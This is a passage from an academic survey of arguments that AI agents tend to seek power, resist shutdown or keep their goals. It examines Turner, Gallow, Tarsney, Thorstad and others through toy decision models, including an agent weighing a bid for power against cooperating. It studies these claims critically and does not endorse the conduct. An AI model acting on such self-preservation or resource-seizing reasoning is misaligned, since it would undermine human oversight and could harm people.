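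This supports the reader's view that Gallow's model leaves out an important reason to want resources. A person who wants a warm house usually also likes a slightly less warm one, so it would be strange to treat the two preferences as unrelated. But the example doesn't support the claim about "nearly all goals", because the size of the majority depends on how far the goals typically are from what the agent can already do.

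### Goals about whole histories

A grand-world goal can concern everything an agent does and sees. Reinforcement learning researchers describe such goals with a utility function over action-observation histories, which are complete records of the agent's actions and what it observed after each one.

Suppose a machine has a screen and two buttons, red and blue, and presses a button three times. If it presses red first, the screen goes blank permanently, but the machine can keep pressing. If it presses blue first, the screen shows the colour of each press. The table counts the results that each kind of goal distinguishes. Suppose also that the machine's utilities for those results are independent draws from one distribution, and that it always gets the result with the highest utility.

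| What the goal can concern | Results after pressing red first | Results after pressing blue first | Chance of pressing blue first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every press and every screen | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| The sequence of screens | 1 | 4 | 80% |
| The last screen | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| Whether the last screen is blank | 1 | 1 | 50% |

With ten presses, the second row would have 1 result against 512, and the chance of pressing blue first would be 99.8%. In the first row, the chance would still be 50%, because each button would begin 512 histories.

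In *When Most VNM-Coherent Preference Orderings Have Convergent Instrumental Incentives* (2021), Turner generalises from cases like the first row. "VNM" stands for John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proved that anyone whose preferences among lotteries meet certain consistency conditions acts as if maximising expected utility. Turner shows that reshuffling the outcomes in such preferences reshuffles the matching utility function in the same way. So where most reshuffled utility functions favour staying alive, most reshuffled preferences do too, and learning that an agent is consistent is some evidence that it will try to stay alive. But Turner argues that consistency over action-observation histories gives us no information about what an agent will do.

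Gallow's proof of Proposition 2 helps explain why. A robot that twitches at random is consistent if it assigns its highest utility to the history containing exactly those twitches. If goals can be this specific, an observer can describe any behaviour as successfully pursuing some goal.

However, the even split in the table depends on counting the machine's presses even after they stop having any effect. If pressing red first destroyed the machine, it couldn't press anything else, and only one history would begin with red. The chance of pressing blue first would then be 80% even for goals about every press and every screen. Standard models of reinforcement learning let the agent choose an action at every step, so they can treat a destroyed agent as one that goes on acting to no effect. That is convenient mathematically, but it lets goals depend on differences between actions that a destroyed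 agent could not really take.

The split also depends on which details the model includes. Suppose someone installs a recorder that logs every press, even when the screen is blank, and the machine's goals can concern the log. The recorder doesn't change what the machine can do to the screen, yet the chance that the machine presses blue first falls from 80% to 50%. The physical world might act as a recorder too, since a sufficiently detailed description of a room could include traces of everything that happened in it. Counting all the goals in such a detailed model would help little in predicting which button a machine with an ordinary goal would press.

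### Are realistic goals less detailed?

One reply to the result about histories is that realistic goals don't depend on most of this detail. A chess program's goal concerns who wins, and a delivery robot's concerns where the parcel ends up. Two histories that differ only in a small motor movement are equally good under either goal.

The reply is reasonable, but less detailed goals don't always produce more convergence. In the table, the tendency to keep the screen on is strongest for goals about the sequence of screens, weaker for goals about the last screen, and absent for goals about whether the last screen is blank. To predict a tendency, we need to know which distinctions a goal depends on, and whether one first step gives the agent control over more of them.

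*When Most VNM-Coherent Preference Orderings Have Convergent Instrumental Incentives* quotes John Wentworth on why such control might matter. In a real-time strategy game, players can create and destroy units and buildings, so over a long game the position depends mainly on a few resource counts. More generally, Wentworth argues that only a few of the things near an agent affect anything far away. Agents with goals about distant things will therefore compete for the same few things, even if their goals have nothing else in common.

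This explanation has an advantage over counting histories because it identifies a feature of the world that makes resources useful. Splitting one outcome into ten doesn't change how much a pile of steel affects events a year from now. But the explanation applies only to agents that care about distant or later events. An agent that cares only about performing a certain movement now has no use for the steel.

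Many agents may care about both their present acts and the future. A commenter on *Is "VNM-agent" one of several options* argues that caring about the future leads to instrumental convergence unless other concerns override it. The commenter mentions language models trained to prefer being helpful and honest now and also to prefer remaining so. Wanting to remain helpful and honest gives a model some reason to protect its future, but wanting to be honest now might stop it from lying to do so.

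The stronger such concerns are, the more they weaken the tendency. Suppose the machine with three presses has a goal about the sequence of screens, with normally distributed utilities, but also likes or dislikes each possible first press for its own sake. If its preferences about the first press are typically as strong as its preferences about each sequence of screens, the chance that it presses blue first falls from 80% to about 71%. If they are three times as strong, the chance falls to about 59%. These figures assume that its preferences about the two buttons are random and unrelated to what the buttons do. A machine designed to strongly dislike pressing blue could press red nearly every time, even though it would have preferred the screen to stay on.

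## Can options be ranked by power without knowing the goals?

The machine with two buttons was more or less likely to press blue first depending on what its goal could be about. If we know nothing about an agent's goals, we might still hope to say which of its options gives it more power. The simplest way to try is to count what the agent could do after taking each option.

### Counting options

Economists have tried to rank menus of options by how much freedom of choice they offer, without knowing what the chooser wants. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, Pattanaik and Xu (1990) proposed three conditions for such a ranking. All menus with only one item offer the same freedom. A menu of two items offers more freedom than a menu with only one of them. Adding the same new item to two menus doesn't change which offers more freedom. They proved that anyone who accepts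 all three conditions must rank menus by the number of items.

For example, someone who can get to work only by bus has as much freedom as someone who can go only by train. If each also gets a bicycle, they still have equal freedom, so {bus, bicycle} ties with {train, bicycle}. In the same way, {bicycle} ties with {taxi}, and adding a train to both shows that {train, bicycle} ties with {train, taxi}. So {bus, bicycle} ties with {train, taxi}, although the two menus share no options.

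Counting the items on a menu ignores how good they are. *Ranking Sets of Objects* (Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, 2001) explains that this could suit someone who wants to measure only freedom. But someone who wants flexibility because her tastes might change would still prefer a menu with one good item to a menu with one bad item.

A more serious problem is that near-identical options count separately. By the condition about adding items, a red car gives as much extra freedom to someone who already has a blue car as to someone who has only a train. Pattanaik and Xu recognized this problem, and in 2000 they proposed counting groups of similar options instead. This requires deciding which options are similar, and a yes-or-no answer is crude because it ignores degrees of similarity. If we call trams and buses dissimilar, a tram and a bus count for as much as a tram and a helicopter.

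Basteck and Lojkine (2025), in *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, use preferences to group options. They study rules that turn people's reported preferences into an outcome, such as a procedure for assigning flats. They treat two outcomes as the same for a person if she would be indifferent between them under every preference she could have. The red and blue cars count as one option if none of her possible preferences depends on colour, and as two if any does. This avoids double counting in a principled way, but it requires a list of the preferences she might have. If we know nothing about an agent's goals, any difference might matter to it, so we can't group any options.

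Basteck and Lojkine also compare menus by inclusion, which tells us more than counting the options does. They consider rules under which nobody gains by misreporting her preferences, and assume that any outcome that matters to a person could be her favourite. Under these conditions, one rule never leaves her worse off than another if and only if its menu always contains everything on the other rule's menu. A menu that is only longer can still leave her worse off, as may happen when three bus routes replace a car.

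The power-seeking theorems count reshuffled goals, not options, but their results still depend on the number of states in the model. We could enlarge the majority of goals that favoured leaving the robot on just by dividing its kitchen into ten places. Barberà and colleagues similarly warn that, in decisions under uncertainty, the number of circumstances in which an act leads to some outcome may only reflect how someone chose to divide up those circumstances.

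### Replacing shutdown with Dreamland

Thorstad uses this weakness to argue against the claim that most goals favour avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues' examples represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave. Thorstad replaces that state with Dreamland, a network of states that the agent can move between in one step but can never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

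If Dreamland is large enough, the futures available there include copies of all those available outside. Turner and colleagues' own theorem then implies that, at every discount rate, entering Dreamland is at least as good as staying outside for most reward functions. For example, the robot could switch itself off or settle in one of three rooms. If its goal rewards just one of these four destinations, switching off is best for only one goal in four. If 97 dream states replace the single off state, going to sleep is best for 97 goals in 100.

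Defenders of the theorem could accept this result, but Thorstad argues that designers could then easily remove the danger by teaching AI systems about Dreamland. Defenders could instead say that a sophisticated agent would notice that the dream states are all much alike and value them about equally. Thorstad has a lot of sympathy with this answer but thinks it gives up the counting argument. If a large network of states can matter no more to an agent than one state does, we can't infer much about the agent's behaviour from the fact that a model represents shutdown as one state.

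Even if we accept the result, it is less reassuring than it sounds. Dreamland is the best option for most goals in the model because each goal can rank every dream separately. But a machine that only wants to deliver parcels gains nothing from a choice of 97 dreams. A machine with a favourite dream would need a working computer to dream on. In the model, nobody can interrupt it, but in practice someone could unplug the computer, so the machine would have a reason to prevent that before it went to sleep.

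The other answer is more promising because it can keep some comparisons between staying awake and sleeping. Suppose the robot's goal concerns only where a parcel ends up, which can be the corridor or any of the three rooms. Going to sleep leaves the parcel in the corridor, whatever the robot dreams. Staying awake lets the robot leave it there or put it in any room, so staying awake is at least as good for every goal of this kind. If no two places are ranked equally, staying awake is strictly better for three quarters of the possible rankings, however many dreams are added.

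This reply works, but it assumes that the robot cares about parcels and not about dreams. The theorem doesn't justify that assumption, because it counts every way of reassigning rewards among the states, including those that give different dreams different rewards. The assumption is reasonable for a system that people build to do work in the world, but it is information about the system's goals. Thorstad is therefore right that the structure of the model alone can't establish the conclusion about shutdown.

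### Relabelling the outcomes

Ranking by inclusion requires no counting, but it leaves most real choices unranked, so Tarsney looks for a looser relation. If we don't know what an agent wants, its power shouldn't depend on which outcomes it can bring about. A form on which a student can name North or South should give her as much power as one on which she can name South or River. Tarsney calls the looser relation permuted inclusion. One position confers at least as much power as another if its option set contains a copy of the other's with the outcomes relabelled, and more power if it also contains further lotteries. Turner and colleagues' theorems also use copies, but they relabel states instead of outcomes.

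Proposition 3 is that permuted inclusion is weakly but not strictly convergent. This means a random agent is always at least as likely to choose more power of this kind as less, but not always more likely. The weak result follows from the same swapping argument as in Turner and colleagues' theorems, which applies because Tarsney's distributions of goals treat all outcomes alike. The agent is not always more likely to choose more power because the lotteries added to the copy may not change any agent's choice.

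Tarsney's counterexample can be illustrated with the student's halls. One form gives her a 1/2 chance of North, 1/3 of South and 1/6 of River. A more flexible form lets her choose between the lotteries (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6), with the halls in the same order. If we swap North and South, the lottery on the inflexible form becomes the first of the two on the flexible form, so the flexible form confers more power. But the chance of River is always 1/6, so her choice depends only on whether she prefers North or South. She takes the inflexible form if she prefers North and the flexible one if she prefers South, and these preferences are equally likely. The second lottery on the flexible form only moves more probability from North to South, which appeals to students who would have chosen that form anyway.

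Permuted interiority rules out such cases by requiring the relabelled set to lie inside the larger one without touching its edge. By Proposition 4, this relation is strictly convergent. For every agent that isn't indifferent between all options, the larger set contains something strictly better than the best lottery in the copy. An agent that only slightly preferred the smaller set to its copy will therefore prefer the larger set to both, and because of these agents, more agents prefer the larger set than prefer the smaller one.

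Even so, permuted interiority isn't absolutely convergent, because some agents still choose less power. Suppose one action lets an agent have either of two outcomes for certain, or any mixture of them, and another action leads to a coin toss between two other outcomes. If we swap the two pairs, the coin toss becomes an even mixture of the first two outcomes, which the first action already allows, so the first action confers more power. But an agent that prefers both results of the coin toss to either of the first two outcomes will choose the coin toss. If utilities are independent draws, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the coin toss is the best choice about 29% of the time.

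Relabelling lets us compare more positions, but it also brings back the Dreamland problem. If every dream is a separate outcome, a large enough Dreamland contains a relabelled copy of everything the agent could do awake, so sleeping gives the agent more power than waking. Ordinary inclusion would leave the two unranked.

### Goals that are easy or hard to satisfy

Tarsney's Proposition 5 shows that no ranking of every pair of positions by power can be convergent under all the distributions of goals that Tarsney allows. This includes the ranking produced by a numerical measure Tarsney considers, which defines an agent's power as the average, over all possible sets of outcomes, of the highest probability the agent can give to each set.

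Suppose there are now four halls. An exclusion form lets a student rule out one hall, and the office then gives her each of the other three with probability 1/3. A request form lets her name one hall, and she gets that hall with probability 1/2 and each of the others with probability 1/6. The table shows her expected utility from each form if she fills it in the best way for her goal.

| Her goal | Exclusion form | Request form |
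|---|---|---|
| One hall is worth 0, the other three 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One hall is worth 1, the other three 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Two halls are worth 1, the other two 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

A student who likes every hall but one most wants protection against that one, while a student who likes only one hall most wants a better chance of getting it. For a student who likes half of the halls, the forms are equally good.

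To prove the proposition, Tarsney imagines a population in which almost everyone is easy to please, and any hall is equally likely to be the bad one. Nearly all of these students take the exclusion form. In a population where almost everyone is hard to please, nearly all take the request form. Both populations treat the halls alike, and both can include a few students with every other kind of goal, so they meet Tarsney's conditions. No ranking of the two forms is right for both populations, not even a tie, because equal power would require random students to choose each form equally often in every population. Under the numerical measure, however, the forms are equal, each scoring 31/48, or about 0.65.

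The difficulty also arises with less extreme goals. The exclusion form is better for a student exactly when the middle two of their four utilities add up to more than the highest and lowest. If the utilities are drawn independently from a uniform or normal distribution, this happens half the time. With an exponential distribution, where most utilities are low and a few are much higher, the request form is better 75% of the time. Reversing that distribution, so that most utilities are high and a few are much lower, makes the exclusion form better 75% of the time.

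Tarsney concludes that any definition of power based on first principles alone must either leave some pairs of options unranked or fail to predict what random agents choose. This limits only what we can infer from ignorance. Someone who knows how an agent's utilities are spread can still work out which form it is more likely to choose, without knowing which hall it likes best. POWER gives every state a number only because someone has first chosen a distribution over reward functions, including how rewards are spread.

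### Absolute power

A position of absolute power can be ranked without knowing the goals. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with probability 1. A student who was certain to get whichever hall she chose would have an expected utility of 1 under all three goals in the table. Her option set would contain every possible lottery, so no other position could be better for any goal.

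No real agent is likely to have absolute power, and Tarsney notes that absolute power may be impossible if we describe outcomes in enough detail. For example, someone who has seized control of a country can't bring about the outcome in which she never tried to seize it. But small changes in an agent's options make only small differences to its expected utility, so near-absolute power should be nearly as attractive as absolute power.

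It can still be less attractive than what an agent already has. Suppose a special form gives the student a 97% chance of the hall she names and a 1% chance of each of the others. If she is hard to please, the special form is worth 0.97 to her, compared with 0.5 for the request form. She would give up the request form for any chance above about 52% of getting the special form, even if failure left her in a hall she disliked. If she is easy to please, the special form is worth 0.99, but the exclusion form already guarantees her a hall she likes, so she would turn down the special form even if getting it carried no risk.

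Tarsney allows for this, saying that near-absolute power will tempt most agents unless their prospects are already very good or seeking it would involve great risk or sacrifice. Instrumental convergence may therefore be more informative about AI systems that have a good chance of gaining such power. It may be of little use for understanding systems in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people come nowhere near absolute power, and seeking power is risky and can rule out a quiet private life.

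An agent might also be intrinsically averse to seeking power, and so could refuse even absolute power. Tarsney suggests that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, we have no more reason to expect this aversion than an attraction to seeking power. On balance, the agent might then still be more likely to choose power than not. This reply no longer holds if we know that designers have trained the agent to avoid seeking power.

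A person can also have absolute power in this sense without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all like the same toppings and would go along with any change one of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the toppings. When people want different things and won't defer, one person's ability to get her way limits the others', but Tarsney leaves open when seeking power means taking it from someone else.

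### Avoiding a distribution over goals

*The Veto Variable* instead considers goals one at a time. It concerns an agent that people can switch off, or give a different goal, before it finishes its project. Suppose the project is worth 100 units of utility if nobody intervenes. If there is a 20% chance that someone will intervene, and intervention reduces its value by 50 units on average, the project's expected value is 100 − 0.2 × 50 = 90. Lowering the chance of intervention to 10% raises the expected value to 95. This calculation is the same whatever the project is. The paper presents the argument as an answer to Gallow because it gives the direction of the incentive without assuming anything about how goals are distributed.

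The argument applies only if the agent must keep operating for some time, with its goal unchanged, in order to succeed. Its goal must not itself require that people exist and live well. The agent must also see no benefit in being corrected, whether to learn about its goal or to catch its mistakes. Finally, the cases we compare must differ only in how likely people are to intervene. People's ability to intervene, the resources they supply to the agent, and the harm an intervention would do to its project must stay the same. *The Veto Variable* accepts that these conditions make the claim "nearly analytic", or true almost by definition.

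So the argument avoids a distribution over goals, but only for agents that meet its conditions. It uses the demanding standard of being useful for every goal, and applies it to a class of cases chosen to meet that standard. The class excludes an agent that can start an irreversible process and then has nothing left to do, because switching it off afterwards does not hinder its goal. To say that an unknown agent probably has the incentive, we would need to know how likely it is to belong to the class, which requires a distribution over agents and their goals.

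Agents outside the class can have the opposite incentive. Suppose half of all interventions leave the agent 50 units worse off, and the other half prevent mistakes that would have left it 70 units worse off. The agent then gains 10 units per intervention on average, so it would prefer more of them. An agent that is unsure of its own objective may also want people to be able to switch it off, because their decision to do so is evidence that carrying on would have been a mistake. *The Veto Variable* accepts both exceptions. It conjectures that agents usually see no benefit in correction, but acknowledges that the evidence is mixed and that whether a particular system sees a benefit depends on its training.

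Even when the direction of the incentive is clear, the incentive may be too small to matter. Hardware failures and resource shortages also threaten almost any long project, and the argument doesn't establish that human intervention is a bigger threat. In the example, halving the chance of intervention gains the agent 5 units, so it has no reason to try if the attempt would lose it 6. If people trust the agent and the chance of intervention is only 1%, removing that chance would gain it half a unit.

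## Does being useful for most goals make something likely to be pursued?

In his definition, Bostrom infers that agents are likely to pursue what would help with many goals. Gallow splits this inference into two theses. The first is that an agent with unknown desires would probably find it valuable to have power, technology, resources and so on. The second is that it would probably be rational for the agent to pursue them. Predictions about what AI systems will do depend on the second thesis, and Gallow denies that it follows from the first. A billion dollars might help Gallow achieve various ends, but Gallow is not at all likely to try to become a billionaire, because the wealth isn't worth the time it would take and the attempt might fail.

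Gallow thinks that talk of incentives obscures the difference between two claims. Saying that an AI "will be incentivised" to get resources may mean that the resources would be useful once it had them, or that trying to get them would be rational. People can defend the first claim, which is easier to establish, and then draw conclusions that need the second.

### A resource that isn't worth seeking

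Suppose a man can earn £20,000 by taking a second job for a year. The table shows invented figures for his chance of achieving each of four goals if he carries on as he is, if someone gives him the money, and if he earns it.

| His only goal | No extra money | £20,000 as a gift | £20,000 from the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a house | 20% | 60% | 50% |
| Finish a novel this year | 50% | 60% | 30% |
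| Learn Portuguese this year | 60% | 75% | 45% |
| Run a marathon this year | 40% | 45% | 15% |
| **Average** | **42.5%** | **60%** | **35%** |

The gift helps with all four goals, so the money meets even the demanding standard of being useful for every goal. But the job is worth taking only if he wants a house. If he is equally likely to have any of the four goals, the chance that he turns the job down is three in four.

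This is consistent with Tarsney's propositions, which compare positions an agent can simply choose between. The job would put the man in a position with more money but less time, where he would lack some of the options he has now.

### Do the costs shrink for more capable agents?

Gallow reports a common reply that a superintelligent agent could get resources, technology and so on with much less sacrifice than people can, so it would be more willing to pursue them. In the example, earning the money instead of receiving it lowers the man's chance of success by 10 percentage points if he wants a house and by 30 if he has one of the other goals. If he worked fast enough to cut these losses to a quarter of their size, the job would be worth taking for every goal except the marathon, where the money adds 5 points and earning it takes away 7.5.

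Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so to assume that the drawbacks are small is to assume something about the agent's desires. If we can infer little about an agent's desires from its intelligence, we shouldn't make that assumption without empirical evidence.

This answer is convincing when the agent objects to what it would have to do. If it hates deceiving people, getting better at deception won't change that. The answer is less convincing when the drawbacks are lost time and the risk of failure. For most goals, those matter only because they reduce the chance of success, and a faster, more skilful agent loses less time and is less likely to fail.

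But greater ability can also reduce what an agent has to gain from more resources. If the man wrote so well that he had a 97% chance of finishing the novel anyway, £20,000 could add at most three percentage points. We therefore can't infer that more capable agents will seek more resources just because resources are easier for them to get. The inference is safer for a goal that an agent can always advance further, such as calculating digits of π.

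### What counts as promoting a goal?

Bostrom defines convergent means as those that "increase the chances" of success, and Sharadin asks what the increase is relative to. Sharadin assumes that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something exactly when doing it promotes one of its goals. The question is then whether trying to acquire extreme amounts of physical resources promotes almost any goal.

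On probabilistic accounts, an action promotes a goal if it raises the chance of success above some baseline. Sharadin gives counterexamples to three baselines that philosophers have proposed:

- The baseline might be the chance of success if the agent does nothing. Suppose Artie has applied for a job and will get it only by doing nothing at all. Doing nothing guarantees the job, but it can't raise the chance above what it is when Artie does nothing.
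- It might be the chance of success if the agent doesn't perform the action. Suppose an email to either the chair or the dean would get Artie the job, and Artie will write to the dean if not to the chair. Writing to the chair guarantees the job without making it any more likely.
- It might be the chance of success just before the action. Artie, now hoping for tenure, has an 88% chance of deciding to publish regularly, a 10% chance of deciding to publish sporadically and a 2% chance of deciding not to publish. The chances of tenure are then 95%, 75% and almost zero. Before the decision, Artie's overall chance is about 91%, so publishing sporadically counts as a step away from tenure, although it is far better than not publishing.

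Sharadin's solution is to compare one action with another. Publishing sporadically promotes Artie's goal compared with never publishing, but not compared with publishing regularly. Claims about resources need a comparison too. For almost any goal, acquiring extreme amounts of resources is better than acquiring none, but this is dangerous only if an agent has to choose between the two. Sharadin compares this claim to the claim that, whatever a man called Brett wants, he has a reason to cook and eat people rather than eat poison, which should worry us only if we expect Brett to face that choice.

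Sharadin rejects the claim that almost every goal favours acquiring extreme rather than moderate amounts of resources, which would be more worrying if true. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum right now is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million, and someone who wants to belong to the middle class would do worse with extreme wealth.

On the other kind of account, which is based on fit, an action promotes a goal if it makes the world match the goal's content more closely. For example, if an agent wants to count every grain of sand, counting one more promotes that goal. But having a million and one dollars instead of a million doesn't bring the world any closer to one in which the gum buyer has gum. Sharadin finds that on this account, too, extreme resources promote a goal only if the goal itself involves them.

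However, the fit-based account alone seems to rule out ordinary preparation. On this account, a woman who wants to visit her sister would not promote the visit by earning the fare, because having the money is no part of what she wants. Sharadin acknowledges that defenders of the account usually combine it with a probabilistic one, but replies that the combination again requires a comparison.

Sharadin concludes that neither account supports dangerous convergence, and that we should not accept the argument without an account that does. The problem with baselines matters less for the mathematical results, because Tarsney, like Turner and colleagues, compares one option with another. But the point about moderate amounts still applies, because showing that more options are often better doesn't settle whether an agent that already has plenty would make an effort to get more.

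Sharadin also considers open-ended goals, such as calculating the digits of π, for which more resources always seem better. One reply is that nobody has shown that most possible goals are like this. Another is that extreme amounts of resources are harder to get than moderate amounts, and trying to get them may fail in worse ways. The strength of this second reply depends on how the agent values progress. Suppose the agent can certainly get enough resources to calculate a billion digits. It could instead try to get enough for a hundred billion, but if it fails, it calculates none. If it values every digit equally, it should try when its chance of success is above 1%. If a billion digits already give it 90% of the utility of a hundred billion, it should try only when the chance is above 90%.

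### Does an agent have to keep its goal?

Keeping a goal often takes no effort, so the objection about effort is weaker here. But in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to keep their goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. The convergence thesis concerns means-rationality, because it is supposed to apply whatever an agent's ends are.

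Suppose a machine wants to plant trees and can plant 100 a day for two days. It does everything it can to plant trees on the first day, then drops the goal overnight. On the second day it plants none, but it no longer has a goal that requires any. Southan, Ward and Semler argue that dropping the goal would not be irrational, but they don't predict that machines will do so.

The main reply is that the failure happens during the night. When the machine decides, it still wants trees, and it can foresee that dropping the goal will leave it with 100 instead of 200. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* gives the standard form of this argument: a system that cares only about maximising its utility function will never choose an action that it predicts will alter that function.

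The dispute depends on which goal the machine uses to judge the second day. If it uses the goal it has when deciding, it prefers 200 trees to 100 and keeps that goal. If it judges each day by the goal it will have on that day, it doesn't count the missing trees as a loss. But a machine that judges this way would have a reason to give itself a trivially easy goal, which would be odd for a machine whose current goal is trees.

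Expected utility models normally use the agent's present goal, as Gallow does in the calculations that show a tendency to keep one's desires. The reply therefore works for the agents in these models, with the exceptions that Bostrom and Omohundro already allow. It doesn't show that every agent must keep every goal. For example, a thirsty person wants water, but she has no reason to stay thirsty just to keep wanting it.

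### How much power would an agent pursue?

An agent may want some power without wanting to take over the world. Thorstad therefore divides the argument into three claims. The first two make up Bostrom's inference. "Goal Realization" is the claim that certain things would help with a wide range of goals, and "Goal Pursuit" is the claim that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those things. "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit" adds that the agents would pursue them to such a degree that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

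Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even if guaranteed to get away with it, because fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare matter too. Most people pursue money to some extent, far fewer would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone seeks total control over humanity. Thorstad thinks so few people seek such control partly because most wouldn't want it even if they could have it.

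*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes the same point about survival, which may help with one of an agent's goals but not with the whole set. Suppose a robot wants to deliver parcels and also to follow instructions. If someone tells it to switch itself off, staying on would help it deliver parcels but would mean disobeying. We can't predict its choice without knowing how much each goal matters to it.

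This objection is stronger against informal arguments than against the theorems. A utility function already includes how an agent weighs its concerns against each other, so when one of Tarsney's random agents chooses more power, it has taken its other concerns into account. The theorems can't show how likely a real system is to have concerns like Thorstad's.

Some writers argue from Goal Pursuit to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit by claiming that AI systems will be misaligned, meaning that they will have goals that people don't intend or want. But Thorstad points out that a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned too. The argument only works if the misalignment is much worse than that. An agent might see far less wrong with disempowering people than it should, which Thorstad calls "catastrophic underweighting", or it might value something else so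 highly that an achievable amount of it would outweigh the harm of disempowering them, which he calls "rapid swamping".

The gains from seizing resources can swamp an agent's concern for people even when that concern is strong. Suppose an agent counts the disempowerment of humanity as a loss of 1,000 units of utility, but gains 10 for each unit of resources it seizes by disempowering people. If it could seize 500 units, it would gain 5,000 and go ahead. A second agent, whose gains levelled off at 800, would never go ahead, however much it could seize. Both agents find resources useful, so usefulness alone doesn't tell us whether an agent would disempower people to get them.

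Thorstad accuses Turner and colleagues of "premise shifting", or arguing for a different claim from the one they need. Their theorems most naturally support the claim that if an AI were already pursuing goals that would disempower humanity, it would resist attempts to shut it down. This helps explain why people might be unable to stop such an AI, but not why an AI would have such goals.

Thorstad considers two ways to fill the gap. One is to argue that keeping options open requires an agent to take as many resources as it can, both to use them and to stop people from using them against it. But an agent can value its options without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe. The other is to argue that the theorems already show that agents seek power. But power here means being well placed to achieve one's goals, so an agent that wants to be well placed to save the whales would count as seeking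 power.

Thorstad is right that the theorems don't establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. In some circumstances, though, avoiding shutdown may still lead agents to disempower people. Thorstad allows that the argument would succeed if agents saw disempowering humanity as necessary to prevent shutdown.

### Which situations?

Gallow notes that there is no natural way to spread probabilities over decisions, and the second job shows why this matters. When the man could do the work faster, the share of his possible goals that favoured taking the job rose from one quarter to three quarters. We can't say whether he would probably take a job without knowing how often he gets each kind of offer. Listing the possible offers doesn't help, because we can invent as many of either kind as we like.

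We can instead ask what situations AI systems are likely to be in. Tarsney expects convergence to be less informative about agents in a world like today's, where seeking power is usually risky. In reply to the critic Rory Svarc, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest that hostile surroundings could make convergence more dangerous. People might constantly destroy AI systems and replace them with better ones, take the products of their labour, and frustrate most of their goals, which would make a desire for survival or power more likely to lead to catastrophe.

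Both suggestions can be right, because hostility can make cooperation less useful to an agent and also make a bid for power less likely to succeed. Suppose a bid has a 60% chance of success, and the agent has a 95% chance of achieving its goal if the bid succeeds and no chance if it fails. The bid then gives it a 57% chance overall. If people treat the agent well and it has a 90% chance without the bid, it should cooperate. If they treat it so badly that it has only a 30% chance without the bid, it should make the bid. But hostile people may also guard against such bids. If the bid's chance of success falls to 30%, making it gives the agent only a 28.5% chance overall, and even the badly treated agent does slightly better by cooperating.

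Svarc also objects that AI systems might want power without wanting it enough to destroy humanity. States, for example, compete for power without wiping each other out. Cappelen and colleagues sympathize with this point but reply that states also deter one another, which requires roughly comparable strength. People may be unable to deter AI systems that are far more powerful than they are.

They propose breaking the risk into three questions. How likely is an AI to seek power and self-preservation at some point? How likely is humanity to treat it very badly at that point? If both happen, how likely is a catastrophe? With invented answers of 50%, 40% and 20%, the risk is 4%. That would be enough for their purposes, because they treat instrumental convergence as only one of several reasons to doubt that alignment will succeed. Their method requires a forecast of how people will treat AI systems,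 which can't be derived from any theorem about goals, but it doesn't require a distribution over every possible decision.

### Is one agent's gain another's loss?

An agent can sometimes gain power without taking anything from anyone else. Gallow notes that if power means the ability to pursue one's own ends, there is no reason to assume that any power an AI gains is power humanity loses. For example, Tarsney's deferential friends each had complete power over the pizza toppings.

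Suppose one of the friends now insists on anchovies. The others lose all their power over the toppings, because the pizza will have anchovies whatever they suggest. But she gains no power, since she could already have had anchovies by asking. If the pizzeria then lets each person choose the toppings for their own slice, her insistence no longer limits the others. So the total amount of power in a group can fall or rise, depending on how people behave and which outcomes they have to share.

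Tarsney argues that when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, one that seeks power will also, to some extent, seek to disempower the others. The extent probably depends on which item on Bostrom's list it is seeking. An agent can learn a bus timetable and leave it just as useful to others, but two agents can't burn the same tonne of fuel. Even with fuel, conflict depends on how much each agent wants. If there are 100 tonnes and an agent needs ten to finish its project, it can leave 90 for everyone else. An agent that can always use another tonne has a reason to take the other 90 too, unless it would lose more than it gained by doing so.

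## Are the goals an AI system learns like a random sample of all goals?

An agent that can always use another tonne of fuel is a bigger threat to its neighbours than one that needs only ten tonnes, so it matters which kind a developer is likely to get. The convergence theorems don't settle this, because they describe agents with randomly drawn or reshuffled goals, whereas an AI system's goals, if it has any, come from its training.

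### Values that could not easily have been different

Thorstad objects that facts about rearranged goals are "motivationally inert", because an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearranged versions of them. If a robot prefers being switched off to every other outcome, it will switch itself off, even if most rearrangements of its values would have kept it running.

Thorstad considers a reply based on interpreting the theorems as claims about luck. On this reply, the robot could easily have ended up with one of the rearranged goals if its designers had trained it slightly differently, so designers who train many such robots should expect many of them to resist shutdown.

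Thorstad answers with the example of an old lady who wants to cross the street. Thorstad values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives the values of someone who enjoys robbery and hates helping. But it isn't plausible that Thorstad could easily have had those values, even with different parents, genes and upbringing.

Adding more possible crimes hardly raises Thorstad's chance of growing up to be a criminal, even though it raises the share of value assignments that favour a crime. Suppose he could also blackmail the old lady, valued at −150, or murder her, valued at −500. Helping her is best under only 6 of the 24 ways of assigning the four values to the four options, so the share that favours a crime rises from a half to three quarters. With 99 possible crimes, it would be 99%.

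The example is convincing because upbringing deals directly with helping and robbing, and parents and teachers don't treat the two as interchangeable labels the way reshuffling does. It is less clear what to expect when a person faces a choice unlike anything her upbringing prepared her for. Thorstad acknowledges that the luck reply is hard to assess in Turner and colleagues' model, which doesn't represent learning or training, and concludes that we can't use these theorems to predict behaviour without assumptions about both.

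Thorstad predicts that a superintelligent system, even one trained on imperfect data, should reliably learn that switching itself off is better than disempowering humanity. This prediction needs more support than the example of the old lady provides, because a system might learn what people value without coming to value it too.

### Ngo's objection and Turner's change of mind

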